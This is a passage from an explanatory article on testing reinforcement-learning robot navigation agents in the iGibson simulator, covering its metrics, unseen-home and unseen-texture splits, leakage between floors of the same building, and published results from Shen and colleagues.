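# Testing visual navigation agents in unseen homes and with unseen textures in iGibson

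## Navigation agents, the iGibson simulator and the two scores

A visual navigation agent is a program that steers a robot through a building using images from the robot's camera. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries movements, receives a higher number (the reward) when a movement helps, and gradually shifts towards movements that bring higher rewards. *Gibson Env* (Xia, Zamir and colleagues, 2018) gave the usual reasons for training in simulation, which are that robots are costly and fragile and cannot practise faster than real time in the physical world.

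An agent that does well in the simulated homes it trained in may still fail in a home with a different floor plan, or in the same home with new flooring and repainted walls. Researchers check for this by keeping some homes, and sometimes some surface textures, out of training and scoring the agent on them afterwards. iGibson, a simulator from Stanford University, supports such tests.

Most of this work uses one of two tasks. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gave both their usual definitions. In PointGoal navigation the agent must reach a given coordinate, and in object navigation it must find and reach an object of a named kind, such as a refrigerator. Object navigation is harder in one respect, because the agent is not given the object's location. It has to search, and it needs some prior knowledge of what a refrigerator looks like and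 which rooms tend to contain one.

### One step of a PointGoal agent

The sample configuration in Stanford's *Environments*, a documentation page for iGibson, puts a TurtleBot (a small wheeled base) in a home with a random goal 1 to 10 m away. At each step the agent receives a 640 by 480 pixel colour image, a depth image that gives the distance to each visible surface between 0.8 and 3.5 m, and 228 laser distance readings across 240 degrees. It also receives four numbers that describe the robot's own state and the goal's position relative to the robot. A neural network, the policy, turns these inputs into a forward speed and a turning speed. The simulator then moves the robot, works out any collisions, renders the next images and computes the reward.

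Most of the reward is for progress toward the goal. Stanford describes this term as a reward for lowering a potential. According to Stanford's *igibson.tasks package*, the potential is the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest route the robot could drive around walls. With the sample weights, a step that cuts this distance from 5.00 to 4.97 m earns 0.03, a collision subtracts 0.1, and arrival earns 10. The progress rewards over a whole episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whichever route the robot took, so a detour doesn't by itself reduce their sum. But a detour delays rewards, and the discount factor of 0.99 shrinks later ones, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The episode ends on arrival or, at the latest, after 500 steps.

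At test time the policy is fixed and the reward is no longer used, but the agent still receives its inputs, which determine what the test measures. In *iGibson 1.0*, the paper that introduced the simulator's current set of homes, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2020) gave their depth-camera agent the next ten waypoints on the shortest route to the goal, spaced 0.2 m apart. The simulator computed those waypoints from the walls alone and ignored the furniture. The agent therefore has to avoid furniture but does not have to find its way through an unknown floor plan, so the test measures a narrower skill than "PointGoal navigation in unseen homes" suggests. This is a good example of why Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to state an agent's inputs explicitly.

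### How the agents learn

In model-free learning, the simplest approach, the policy improves directly from rewards, and no part of the system predicts the next image. Shen and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a model-free method in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates how much reward will follow. Training favours some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. *Auxiliary Tasks for Efficient Learning of Point-Goal Navigation* describes poor sample efficiency, meaning that agents need a lot of practice, as a common problem of model-free agents that go from pixels to actions. It adds side tasks, such as predicting depth from the colour image, so that the agent learns more from each step.

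A world model is a learned model that predicts the result of an action. Given the current view and a left turn, for example, it predicts the next view (or a compressed version of it) and the reward. The policy can then train on predicted sequences, which saves simulator steps. However, the world model learns to make these predictions from the training homes. If every kitchen in those homes opens off a hallway, every kitchen in the predicted sequences will too.

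A frozen encoder is an image network that was trained beforehand, often on a large and varied collection of pictures, and stays unchanged while the policy learns. The policy receives the encoder's output, a list of numbers, instead of raw pixels. Because the encoder stays fixed, training in only a few homes cannot distort its visual features. But the policy cannot recover information the encoder discards, and the layers trained on top of the encoder can still learn to rely on features that are useful only in the training homes.

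Domain randomisation and data augmentation both add variety to training. Domain randomisation changes the simulated world before the camera renders it. iGibson can swap the materials in a scene, or replace a table with another model of table in the same spot, for instance every ten episodes. A new wall colour is then consistent from every viewpoint, and a new table also changes the depth image and where the robot can drive. Data augmentation alters the finished image by cropping it or shifting its colours. It takes little compute and also works on photographs, but it cannot replace objects in the scene.

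### iGibson and its fifteen scenes

The homes in iGibson are based on an earlier Stanford project, Gibson, for which Xia and colleagues collected scans of 572 real buildings with 1,447 floors. They chose real spaces because artificial ones tend to simplify how a home looks and is arranged. However, each Gibson scan is a single rigid surface, so a robot can bump into a chair but cannot push it. The scans also have flaws around mirrors and thin parts such as chair legs.

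For iGibson 1.0, Shen and colleagues picked 15 of these scanned scenes, with 108 rooms in total, and rebuilt them from scratch. Annotators marked the walls, floors, doors and windows, then drew a labelled box around every object in 57 categories. The team filled each box with a separate 3D model of the right kind and size. The rebuilt scenes keep the real layout and distribution of furniture, with an average of 75 objects per room, but the objects themselves are substitutes. The Bullet physics engine handles mass, friction and contact, so chairs can slide and doors can swing.

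The renderer produces colour (RGB) images that reflect how rough or metallic each surface is, as well as depth images and several other channels such as object labels. iGibson also simulates LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and can drop some returns at random to imitate a real sensor's failures. With a robot in the scene, the whole simulation averages about 100 steps per second, a little over three times real time.

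Fifteen scenes are not fifteen houses. Stanford's *Scenes*, a list that belongs to the later BEHAVIOR project, contains exactly fifteen names ending in "_int", which match iGibson's set in number and in form. They come from seven buildings:

| Building | Scenes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rs | Rs_int | 1 |
| Ihlen | Ihlen_0_int, Ihlen_1_int | 2 |
| Beechwood | Beechwood_0_int, Beechwood_1_int | 2 |
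| Merom | Merom_0_int, Merom_1_int | 2 |
| Wainscott | Wainscott_0_int, Wainscott_1_int | 2 |
| Benevolence | Benevolence_0_int, Benevolence_1_int, Benevolence_2_int | 3 |
| Pomaria | Pomaria_0_int, Pomaria_1_int, Pomaria_2_int | 3 |

The digit in a scene name such as Ihlen_0_int marks the floor. Two floors of one house may well share a door style or room width, so an agent trained on Ihlen_0_int has arguably already seen some features of Ihlen_1_int.

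"Tested in iGibson" may also refer to homes other than the original fifteen scenes. Stanford's *Datasets* offers the original Gibson scans in a format that iGibson loads, as well as denser versions of the fifteen scenes for iGibson 2.0, released in 2021. Shen and colleagues added importers for more than 12,000 further homes from two collections of floor plans, CubiCasa5K and 3D-Front. These homes have less than half as many objects per room as the original fifteen. More furniture means more obstacles, so scores need to be reported with the name of the scene set and the version.

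iGibson looks dormant, though Stanford has not declared it finished. The latest news on Stanford's project page is from September 2021. The newest version in piwheels' *igibson* package listing from April 2024 is 2.2.2, released in February 2023. Developers last changed the code repository in June 2024, according to data collected in July 2025 by ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. At that point, the repository had 137 open issues and was not archived.

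Work has moved to OmniGibson, iGibson's successor in practice, though Stanford's *Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't use that word. According to that page, iGibson's physics software ruled out high-fidelity rendering, cloth and fluids. OmniGibson runs on NVIDIA's Omniverse platform and has 50 scenes, including the fifteen named above. Its first full release was in March 2024, and Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Updates* (2026) lists a new version of the surrounding BEHAVIOR-1K software as recently as October 2026. The emphasis has shifted to long household tasks. Entrants in Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) attempt 100 of them, and navigation is one of many skills involved. OmniGibson's physics and rendering differ from iGibson's, so its scores can't replace iGibson scores. Anyone who wants to repeat a published iGibson navigation result still needs the old simulator and should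 expect to fix its faults alone.

### Success rate and SPL

The success rate (SR) is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches its goal, but the rule for what counts as reaching it varies. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues recommended that the agent end the episode with a "done" action, so that it gets no credit for stumbling across the goal, and proposed a default tolerance of twice the robot's width. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) requires a stop action within 0.36 m, for a robot that moves in discrete steps of 0.25 m. iGibson's sample configuration also uses 0.36 m, which is one robot width and therefore stricter than the 2018 proposal. It is more lenient in counting an episode as a success once the robot comes within that distance, since the robot controls only its wheel speeds and cannot signal that it has finished.

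The differences are larger for object navigation. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) recommended that the agent stop at a place it can physically occupy, within about 1 m of the object's surface, from which the object is visible. In the iGibson object task used by Shen and colleagues, the target was a lamp, and the agent succeeded if the lamp filled at least 5% of the image. Under that rule, a large floor lamp counts as found from further away than a small table lamp. Success rates from this task and from benchmarks that use the 1 m rule therefore measure different things.

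SR also takes no account of the route. An agent that wanders through every room before arriving scores as well as one that drives straight there. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed SPL, success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

Here N is the number of episodes, and S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The efficiency e of an episode compares ℓ, the length of the shortest route from start to goal, with p, the length of the route the robot took, and cannot exceed 1. Three invented episodes show how it works:

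| Episode | Shortest route ℓ | Route taken p | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m | 7.5 m | success | 6 / 7.5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 m | 10 m | success | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 9 m | 9 m | stuck 0.5 m from the goal at the step limit | 0 |

The success rate is 2/3, or 67%, and SPL is (0.80 + 0.40 + 0) / 3 = 0.40. Efficiency is capped at 1 because a robot that counts as arrived 0.36 m short of the goal may have driven slightly less than ℓ, which would otherwise give it an efficiency above 1.

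SPL cannot exceed the success rate. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, here 0.40 / 0.67 = 0.60, which helps to distinguish an agent that often gets lost from one that arrives by long detours. In 2018 Anderson and colleagues considered an SPL of 0.5 good in reasonably complex homes that the agent had not seen before. They also suggested measuring people on the same episodes to calibrate that figure.

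Batra and colleagues listed several weaknesses of SPL. Episode 3 above scores zero, the same as an episode in which the robot never moved. Small motor errors can decide whether a robot stops just inside or just outside the limit, so nearly identical drives can score either close to the maximum or zero, which makes the average noisy. Turning on the spot does not lower the score, so an agent can look around in a full circle before every move. An extra metre also matters more on a short route, bringing the contribution down to 0.67 on a 2 m route but only to 0.91 on a 10 m route. They concluded that SPL cannot support comparisons between datasets whose routes differ much in length.

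Two variants of SPL address parts of this. SoftSPL, which *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* reports alongside SPL, replaces the yes-or-no success with the fraction of the starting distance that the agent covered, so episode 3 would earn (1 − 0.5/9) × 1 = 0.94. The other variant is for object navigation, where an agent that has to search for the object cannot know the shortest route in advance. *StopWatch* (2026) reports SPL along with a version that compares the agent's path to that of an expert exploring the home without knowing where the object is. Low SPL in object navigation is partly due to the need to search, so it should not count as evidence that the agent moves badly.

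### What "new" can mean in a test

Test episodes are in-distribution when they come from the same scenes and textures as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from scenes, textures or conditions that training did not cover. The generalisation gap is the score in the training scenes minus the score in the held-out scenes. An agent with a success rate of 80% in its training homes and 50% in held-out homes has a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap has to be read alongside both scores, because an agent with success rates of 22% and 20% has a gap of only two points but fails most episodes in both sets of homes. A gap in SPL needs a further check, because routes in the held-out homes may be shorter or longer.

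The mildest form of novelty is a new start and goal in a scene the agent trained in. The agent may never have driven that exact route, but the walls, furniture and colours were all in its training data, so it can succeed by memorising that one floor plan. Scores from these tests are in-distribution, even if the tester draws many new start points.

In a new layout, the rooms connect differently and the doors are elsewhere, so what the policy learned about particular corridors no longer applies. Anderson and colleagues distinguished agents with no prior exposure to a building from agents that first get a recorded tour or a limited budget for exploring, and asked researchers to report the amount of exposure precisely. A held-out home tests an unprepared agent only if the agent gets no tour or exploration budget beforehand.

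New textures change a home's surfaces, for example from grey carpet to oak boards, but not its floor plan. How much this matters depends on the sensor. Simulated depth and LiDAR readings depend on shape, so new materials do not change them, but an agent that relies on colour images may receive images quite unlike its training data. Replacing the furniture with other models in the same places changes the depth readings too. Shen and colleagues tested their camera-based agents in held-out scenes with held-out textures, so layout and appearance changed together. For an agent with a colour camera, a single success rate from such a test cannot show how much each change reduced performance.

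## Choosing which homes and textures to hold out

A split assigns each home to training or testing, and may do the same for textures and furniture models. iGibson has no split for out-of-distribution tests, as Poudel, Pandya and Cipolla (2022) pointed out in *Contrastive Unsupervised Learning of World Model with Invariant Causal Features* before making their own. The older Gibson scans do have splits. Stanford's metadata labels each building as training, validation, test or none in each of four partitions of the collection. Because the labels apply to whole buildings, a tester who follows them cannot train on one floor of a house and test on another. iGibson's fifteen scenes are single floors, and the simulator does not prevent this mistake.

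### Four published splits

Shen and colleagues used one split for two agents, a PointGoal agent with a depth camera and a lamp-finding agent with a colour camera. Poudel and colleagues tested a world model on PointGoal navigation. In *SECANT* (2021), Fan, Wang and colleagues trained a lamp-finding agent in a single room and relied on data augmentation to prepare it for other rooms. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues also trained in a single environment, with a frozen encoder.

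| Split | Task | Inputs to the policy | Training scenes | Test scenes | New surfaces in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | PointGoal | Depth images, robot's speeds, goal position, next ten waypoints | 11 | 4: Rs_int, Beechwood_0_int, Merom_0_int, Pomaria_0_int | Held-out textures, not listed |
| Shen and colleagues | Find a lamp | Colour images only | The same 11 | The same 4 | Held-out textures, not listed |
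| Poudel and colleagues | PointGoal | Colour image, goal and robot positions, robot's speeds | 12 | 3: Ihlen_0_int, Ihlen_1_int, Rs_int | 49 listed textures |
| Fan and colleagues | Find a ceiling lamp | Colour images only | 1, not named | 20: ten floor plans, each with two decorations | New decoration, new lamp textures |
| Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues | PointGoal | Colour image, goal position, robot's speeds | 1: Photo-studio | 7: four indoor (one is Rs), three outdoor | Plain and textured floors |

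The counts in this table are not directly comparable. Poudel and colleagues write in their main text that they trained in "five scenes" and tested in three, but their appendix lists twelve training scenes. They most likely counted buildings for training and floors for testing, since the twelve scenes are all the floors of five buildings. Counted consistently, the split is twelve training floors and three test floors, or five training buildings and two test buildings. *ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, repeats the phrase "five scenes". Someone who reads only the main text of either paper would think the agent learned from fewer than half as many floor plans as it did.

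Fan and colleagues test the agent in twenty rooms built from ten floor plans. Each plan appears once with "easy" decoration and once with "hard" decoration, which looks less like the training room. The twenty rooms therefore provide only ten independent tests of whether the agent can handle a new layout. Most of the ten plans are whole floors of homes, although the paper calls them rooms.

The seven test environments of Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues differ in kind from the other test sets. Only one, Rs, shares its name with an iGibson home, and the others include a carpentry shop and an urban street. The encoder's training images showed environments that had identical geometry and differed only in appearance, and the paper describes its mildest test as a change of floor and background. The split therefore seems to test mainly whether the agent copes with a new look, and to a lesser extent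 whether it can handle a new arrangement of walls.

Results in Rs, the only home in all four test sets, can't be compared fairly because the agents had different tasks there. The depth agent of Shen and colleagues followed waypoints around the walls, while the agent of Poudel and colleagues knew where the goal was but had to find its own way from colour images. It used depth only during training, as a prediction target. The two lamp tasks also differ. Both use the 5% rule, but Fan and colleagues required the lamp to stay above that share of the image for ten consecutive steps (one second at their control rate). Their lamp was also grey in training but had richer textures in the test.

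Training length also varied. Shen and colleagues trained the PointGoal agent for up to 800,000 steps and the lamp agent for up to 200,000. Poudel and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps, and Fan and colleagues trained the first of their two networks for 800,000. If one paper reports a success rate of 45% and another 57%, the difference could come from the method, the task, the inputs, the homes or the length of training. Methods can be ranked only by comparing agents that the same authors ran on the same split.

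### Test homes that share a building with training homes

Shen and colleagues name their four test scenes but not their eleven training scenes. Since eleven and four make fifteen, the training scenes should be the rest of iGibson's set. Poudel and colleagues name all fifteen. The digits below are the floor numbers in the scene names:

| Building | Shen: training | Shen: test | Poudel: training | Poudel: test |
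|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rs | – | its only floor | – | its only floor |
| Ihlen | 0, 1 | – | – | 0, 1 |
| Beechwood | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | – |
| Merom | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | – |
| Pomaria | 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | – |
| Benevolence | 0, 1, 2 | – | 0, 1, 2 | – |
| Wainscott | 0, 1 | – | 0, 1 | – |

For three of Shen's four test scenes (Beechwood_0_int, Merom_0_int and Pomaria_0_int), the training set includes another floor of the same building. Only Rs_int comes from a building the agent never saw in training. In Poudel's split, no building appears in both training and test.

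Fan and colleagues do not name their training room, but their ten test plans come from all seven buildings in iGibson's set. If the training room is also from that set, it shares a building with at least one test plan.

An agent trained on one floor of a house could have an advantage when tested on another, because the two floors often have the same outer walls and the stairs in the same place. If the doors match too, an agent trained on one floor of Beechwood could learn how tightly it must turn to get through the doors on the other. It could also learn the household's furnishing habits, because iGibson keeps the real positions and sizes of the furniture, and one household probably furnished both floors.

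A scan records the owners' actual carpet, paint and sofas, so two floors of a scanned house can look alike in every image. iGibson's substitute furniture and new materials remove much of that likeness. The agent also cannot learn the test floor's plan by training on the floor above, because the inner walls and the routes between rooms differ. Knowing the plan would be of little use to the PointGoal agent of Shen and colleagues anyway, since it receives waypoints. The lamp agent has no waypoints, so it would benefit more from knowing how the rooms tend to connect.

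None of the four papers measures the size of this effect. Shen and colleagues' PointGoal agent did best in Rs_int, the only test home without a sister floor in training, both with and without domain randomisation. This suggests that the effect is small, although Rs_int may simply be an easier home. One could measure the effect properly by training two agents on the same number of scenes, including Beechwood_1_int for only one of them, and comparing their scores in Beechwood_0_int.

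Until someone does this, the safest course is to keep all floors of a building on the same side of the split, which has no downside. Reviewers can check this from the scene names alone by deleting the floor digit and looking for names that occur on both sides.

### Why a split needs validation homes

Most teams save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals during training, and researchers also try several learning rates, network sizes and augmentation settings. Choosing among the resulting policies by their performance in the test homes makes the test score too high.

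An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a team saves ten checkpoints that would all succeed in 40% of episodes in the long run. It tests each one on 100 episodes of its own. Chance alone spreads the measured scores with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the team would report a success rate of 47 or 48% for a policy that is no better than the other nine. More episodes reduce this error, but if the test has only three homes, the team may still pick a checkpoint that happens to suit those three. For example, the checkpoint may turn left more readily, and two of the homes may have their long corridor on the left.

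A separate group of validation homes solves this. The agent does not train in them, and the team can use them as often as it likes to make choices. The team then uses the test homes only once, at the end.

In *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents*, Yokoyama, Luo and colleagues (2021) had 14 homes from the Gibson scans outside their training set. They divided these homes at random into two groups of seven, with 497 episodes per group. For every training run, they picked the checkpoint with the highest success rate in the first group and reported its score in the second.

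Poudel and colleagues list only training and test scenes in their split. This doesn't show that they chose checkpoints by test score. They report results at two fixed points, 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and mostly kept the default settings of the software they built on, which left less room for such choices. But their new method has several components of its own, and the paper names no separate homes in which they could have compared early versions of it.

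Fan and colleagues had no validation rooms in iGibson either, and tuned their learning rates only in the training environment. This prevents the test rooms from influencing the tuning, but it favours settings that work well in one familiar room, which may not work best elsewhere. They also used a different mix of image distortions in iGibson than in their driving tests, without explaining why. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues went further than the other three and set aside three environments, a warehouse, a ballroom and a pavement in Palermo, to check the encoder before the final test in seven others.

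The 2022 iGibson Challenge has the fullest split for iGibson, with eight scenes for training and two held out for development and five for the final test (Stanford Vision and Learning Lab, 2022). Entrants could submit agents to the development scenes and see the results within 24 hours. For the test scenes, they could submit at most five times, in the last 15 days, and saw the results only after the competition ended. The 2021 edition also had development and test phases, according to Google Research's *Presenting the iGibson Challenge on Interactive and Social Navigation* (2021). Yokoyama and colleagues, who won one of its two tracks, also had eight training scenes.

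The eight, two and five scenes again add up to fifteen, the size of iGibson's public set, so the unseen scenes are probably the rest of that set. If so, any entrant could have downloaded them, and the split depended on entrants following the organisers' request to train only on the scenes provided. Any comparison of a new agent with the challenge results likewise depends on the agent having been trained only on those scenes.

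A tester can keep the challenge's proportions without dividing a building:

| Role | Buildings | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Benevolence, Pomaria, Wainscott | 8 |
| Validation | Merom | 2 |
| Test | Beechwood, Ihlen, Rs | 5 |

This leaves only three buildings for training, so each building withheld is a real loss. Someone who wants results comparable with those of Poudel and colleagues can avoid that loss by working in two stages. The tester first removes one building, say Merom, from the twelve training scenes, trains on the other ten, and uses Merom to settle all the choices, including the number of training steps. The tester then trains again from scratch on all twelve scenes with those choices fixed, and tests once in Ihlen and Rs.

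Another option is to train seven times, leaving out a different building each time, and average the seven scores. The result then depends less on which homes happen to be in the test set. This matters in iGibson because single scenes can be unusually hard. All the methods that Poudel and colleagues compared did poorly in Ihlen_1_int. The drawback is computing time. Poudel and colleagues report in *ReCoRe* that one run of 500,000 steps took about three days on a workstation with two graphics cards. At that rate, three runs for each of the seven buildings would take about 63 days.

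Pretraining can undo any of these precautions. iGibson's fifteen scenes are copies of Gibson scans, so an encoder pretrained on the full Gibson collection may already have processed images from the scans behind test scenes such as Ihlen or Rs. Anyone using a frozen encoder should check its training data for the names of the test buildings.

### How iGibson changes materials and objects

Shen and colleagues divided the furniture models into parts and gave the parts materials from the CC0Texture library, so a table might have a wooden top and metal legs. Each material has four image layers, which store the base colour, which areas are metallic, the roughness and the surface normals. The normals are the directions in which tiny bumps and grooves face, and the renderer uses them to shade a flat surface as if it were uneven.

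Material randomisation replaces the material of an object's part with a suitable alternative, such as a different type of wood or metal. A table keeps its shape, and its legs are not given an unsuitable material such as carpet. Shen and colleagues report that colours change starkly but the combinations remain plausible.

Object randomisation changes the shape of objects instead. For example, replacing a four-legged table with one that has a central column can open or close a path underneath for a low robot.

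New textures don't change the input to a policy that uses only depth, because none of the four material layers is used to calculate distances. Even the surface normal layer changes only the shading, not the shape of the surface.

Shen and colleagues' PointGoal test is therefore easier to interpret than its description suggests. The held-out textures were irrelevant to the depth agent, so only the homes and their furniture could be new to it. The lamp agent saw only colour images, so the new textures mattered as well as the new homes and furniture. Shen and colleagues likewise attribute the depth agent's improvement from randomisation to the variety of object shapes, and the lamp agent's to the variety of materials.

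Changing textures can still affect a depth agent if it also changes the physics. iGibson has a table that links each visual material to a friction coefficient, and it can randomise the physical properties of objects along with their looks. A chair may therefore slide less easily after its material changes, which affects a depth agent that bumps into it. A tester can check for this by running the same depth policy through the same episodes with two sets of textures. If the policy picks its actions without randomness and friction is fixed, the two runs should match step by step. A mismatch means that something besides the look of the surfaces has changed.

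### The held-out textures

To hold textures out, a tester removes them from the pool that material randomisation draws on during training, and uses only them in the test. Shen and colleagues do not list the textures they removed, so nobody can repeat their test exactly from the paper. Poudel and colleagues give the numbers of all 49, in 22 categories:

| Category | Held out | Category | Held out |
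|---|---|---|---|
| asphalt | 06, 15 | paint | 05 |
| bricks | 08, 19 | paving stones | 24, 38 |
| concrete | 06, 15, 17 | planks | 07, 09, 16 |
| fabric | 01, 02, 28 | plaster | 03 |
| fabric (carpet) | 02, 05, 13 | plastic | 04, 05 |
| ground | 13, 19 | porcelain | 02, 04 |
| leather | 03, 12 | rocks | 04 |
| marble | 02, 03 | terrazzo | 06, 08 |
| metal | 10, 19 | tiles | 43, 49 |
| metal (diamond plate) | 04 | wood | 02, 05, 16, 22, 32 |
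| moss | 01, 03 | wood floor | 06, 10, 17, 28 |

The gaps in the numbering suggest that every category also has textures that stayed in training. Each test surface is therefore a new example of a familiar category, such as a new wood floor for an agent that has trained on other wood floors. This is a sensible way to imitate a move to another home, where floors are usually of some common type. The test gives only weak evidence about unfamiliar types of surface, and even within a category, a held-out texture may be hard to tell apart from one used in training.

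Holding out whole categories would be stricter. A tester could, for example, reserve all tiles, terrazzo and marble for the test, so that the agent sees hard, patterned floors for the first time there. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues did something similar when they trained the agent only on floors of a single colour and used textured floors in half of the test conditions.

Competitions have also made the milder choice for objects, testing agents only on categories that appear in training. In the 2022 iGibson Challenge, the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab scattered small items such as shoes and toys along the route. It provided 20 items for training and used ten others from the same categories in the evaluation. The RoboTHOR Challenge 2021, an object navigation contest in another simulator, had 60 training and 15 validation scenes. Every type of object in its validation and test episodes also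 appeared in training, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *CVPR 2021 Challenge* (2021). An agent that has to find a named object needs this overlap because it cannot look for a kind of object it has never learned to recognise.

The scenes' default materials can also expose an agent to held-out textures during training. Removing "wood 05" from the randomisation pool has no effect on an agent that trains without randomisation, because that agent sees the surfaces the designers originally chose. If a training home has a cupboard in "wood 05", the texture is not held out for that agent. This matters most when a paper compares agents with and without randomisation on the same held-out textures, as Shen and colleagues did. Listing the default materials of the training scenes and removing them from the test list avoids the problem.

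### Walls, floors and furniture models

Walls and floors fill much of a robot's view, so it matters whether material randomisation includes them. The published descriptions are unclear on this. Shen and colleagues mention annotated materials for both "object and scene models", but describe randomisation as replacing the material of each "object part". Poudel and colleagues likewise write in *ReCoRe* that they held out textures "for all object classes". Their list from 2022 suggests that walls and floors are included, since plaster, bricks, tiles and wood floor cover rooms more often than furniture. This is only indirect evidence, because the list also includes moss and asphalt, which few homes have on any surface.

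A tester can check in a few minutes whether randomisation changes the walls and floors in an installed version. Along with the colour image, iGibson can output an image that labels each pixel with the class of surface it shows. The tester renders the same view before and after randomisation and compares the colours of the pixels labelled as wall or floor.

Changing the textures may also change the lighting. In the fifteen scenes, Shen and colleagues stored the effects of lamps and ambient light directly in the wall, floor and ceiling textures. A new wall material could remove the soft shadow in a corner along with the old paint, and the test would measure the effect of both changes.

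Furniture models are the weakest point in these splits. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Poudel and colleagues list any models that they held out of training, and some reuse is almost certain because iGibson 1.0 has only 570 object models. Its fifteen scenes have 108 rooms with an average of 75 objects each, or about 8,100 objects in total, so the average model appears about 14 times. A held-out home is therefore likely to contain chairs and tables with exactly the same shapes as those in the training homes, though arranged differently and perhaps in a different material.

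For a depth agent, an overlap in object models matters more than a shared building. The agent may have learned to steer around one particular chair from every side, and the test won't show whether it could do the same with a new chair. Object randomisation during training can increase the overlap because it shows the agent more of the collection. To remove the overlap, a tester has to divide the models within each category, for example 80% of the tables for training and the rest for testing, and make sure that the test homes contain only test models.

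### More than 12,000 further homes

iGibson includes only fifteen scenes, from seven buildings, so every choice of what to hold out has so far involved a trade-off. It can also import homes from two collections of floor plans. Using these would avoid most of the trade-offs, but none of the four splits does so.

Shen and colleagues made 6,297 scenes from CubiCasa5K, a collection of about 5,000 annotated plans of real homes in Finland. The annotations include walls, doors, windows and fixed furniture such as closets, sinks and toilets. The team made another 6,049 scenes from 3D-Front, a set of layouts by artists and interior designers. The 3D-Front files needed more repair. The team skipped homes that contained objects without a defined category. Where two pieces of furniture overlapped by more than 80% of their volume, it removed one, and where they overlapped less, it shrank them by up to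 20%.

Shuffling these scenes at random will repeat the building problem on a larger scale. Some CubiCasa5K plans show two floors, and Shen and colleagues turned each of these plans into two scenes, so there are more scenes than plans. Both floors of a plan should go on the same side of the split, as should the two versions of each 3D-Front scene, one with kitchen cabinets that do not open and one without cabinets.

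The imported homes also differ from the original fifteen in ways that affect a test. They are emptier, with an average of 32 objects per room in CubiCasa5K scenes and 37 in 3D-Front scenes. Their walls and floors lack the stored lighting effects, so colour images look flatter. But their furniture comes from the same collection of models as in the original fifteen, so an imported home does not add new furniture models.

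One promising design is to train in a few thousand imported homes, validate in a few hundred others, and hold out all fifteen iGibson scenes for testing. An agent that did poorly in those scenes could have failed because the floor plans were unfamiliar, the rooms were twice as crowded, or the light looked different. It would help to hold out another few hundred imported homes for testing too. Their floor plans are also new to the agent, but their clutter and lighting match the training homes, so a high score there and a low score in the iGibson scenes would point to crowding or lighting as the cause.

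## Running the test and reading the scores

Once the homes and textures have a fixed split, the test itself has six steps:

1. Fix the number of training steps.
2. Train several copies of each agent from different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training.
3. Choose a checkpoint without using the test scenes.
4. Freeze the policy.
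5. Run every agent on the same list of start and goal positions.
6. Report the scores scene by scene, for the training scenes as well as the held-out ones.

Skipping a step means the score could have another explanation. Two experiments by Shen and colleagues are a good example, because they published a score for every test scene but left out several other items on the list.

### Shen and colleagues' two experiments

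To find out whether domain randomisation helps an agent in new homes, Shen and colleagues trained their depth-based PointGoal agent and their lamp-finding agent with and without it, then tested both in the four held-out scenes. Both policies received the last four frames together and processed the images with a nine-layer residual network, a standard type of image network.

The PointGoal agent's success rates were as follows, with SPL in brackets:

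| Test scene | 400,000 steps, without randomisation | 400,000 steps, with | 800,000 steps, without | 800,000 steps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rs_int | 42% (0.41) | 36% (0.35) | 56% (0.50) | 67% (0.60) |
| Beechwood_0_int | 21% (0.21) | 26% (0.25) | 17% (0.14) | 40% (0.37) |
| Merom_0_int | 22% (0.22) | 33% (0.32) | 25% (0.22) | 33% (0.29) |
| Pomaria_0_int | 27% (0.27) | 25% (0.25) | 27% (0.23) | 39% (0.36) |
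| Average | 28% (0.28) | 30% (0.29) | 31.25% (0.27) | 44.75% (0.40) |

At 800,000 steps, randomisation raised the average success rate from 31.25% to 44.75% and SPL from 0.27 to 0.40. (The paper's appendix gives the lower success rate as 31.15%, but the four scenes average 31.25%, as the main text reports.) Successful episodes had an average efficiency of about 0.87 without randomisation and 0.91 with it. Nearly all of the gain in SPL therefore came from reaching the goal more often, which makes sense because the agent's waypoints already mark the shortest route.

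For the lamp agent, the paper gives only success rates:

| Test scene | 100,000 steps, without randomisation | 100,000 steps, with | 200,000 steps, without | 200,000 steps, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rs_int | 43% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Beechwood_0_int | 34% | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Merom_0_int | 47% | 52% | 48% | 64% |
| Pomaria_0_int | 45% | 51% | 55% | 57% |
| Average | 42.25% | 47% | 49.75% | 57.5% |

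At 200,000 steps the gain was 7.75 percentage points, and the randomised agent did better in all four scenes.

### The training budget

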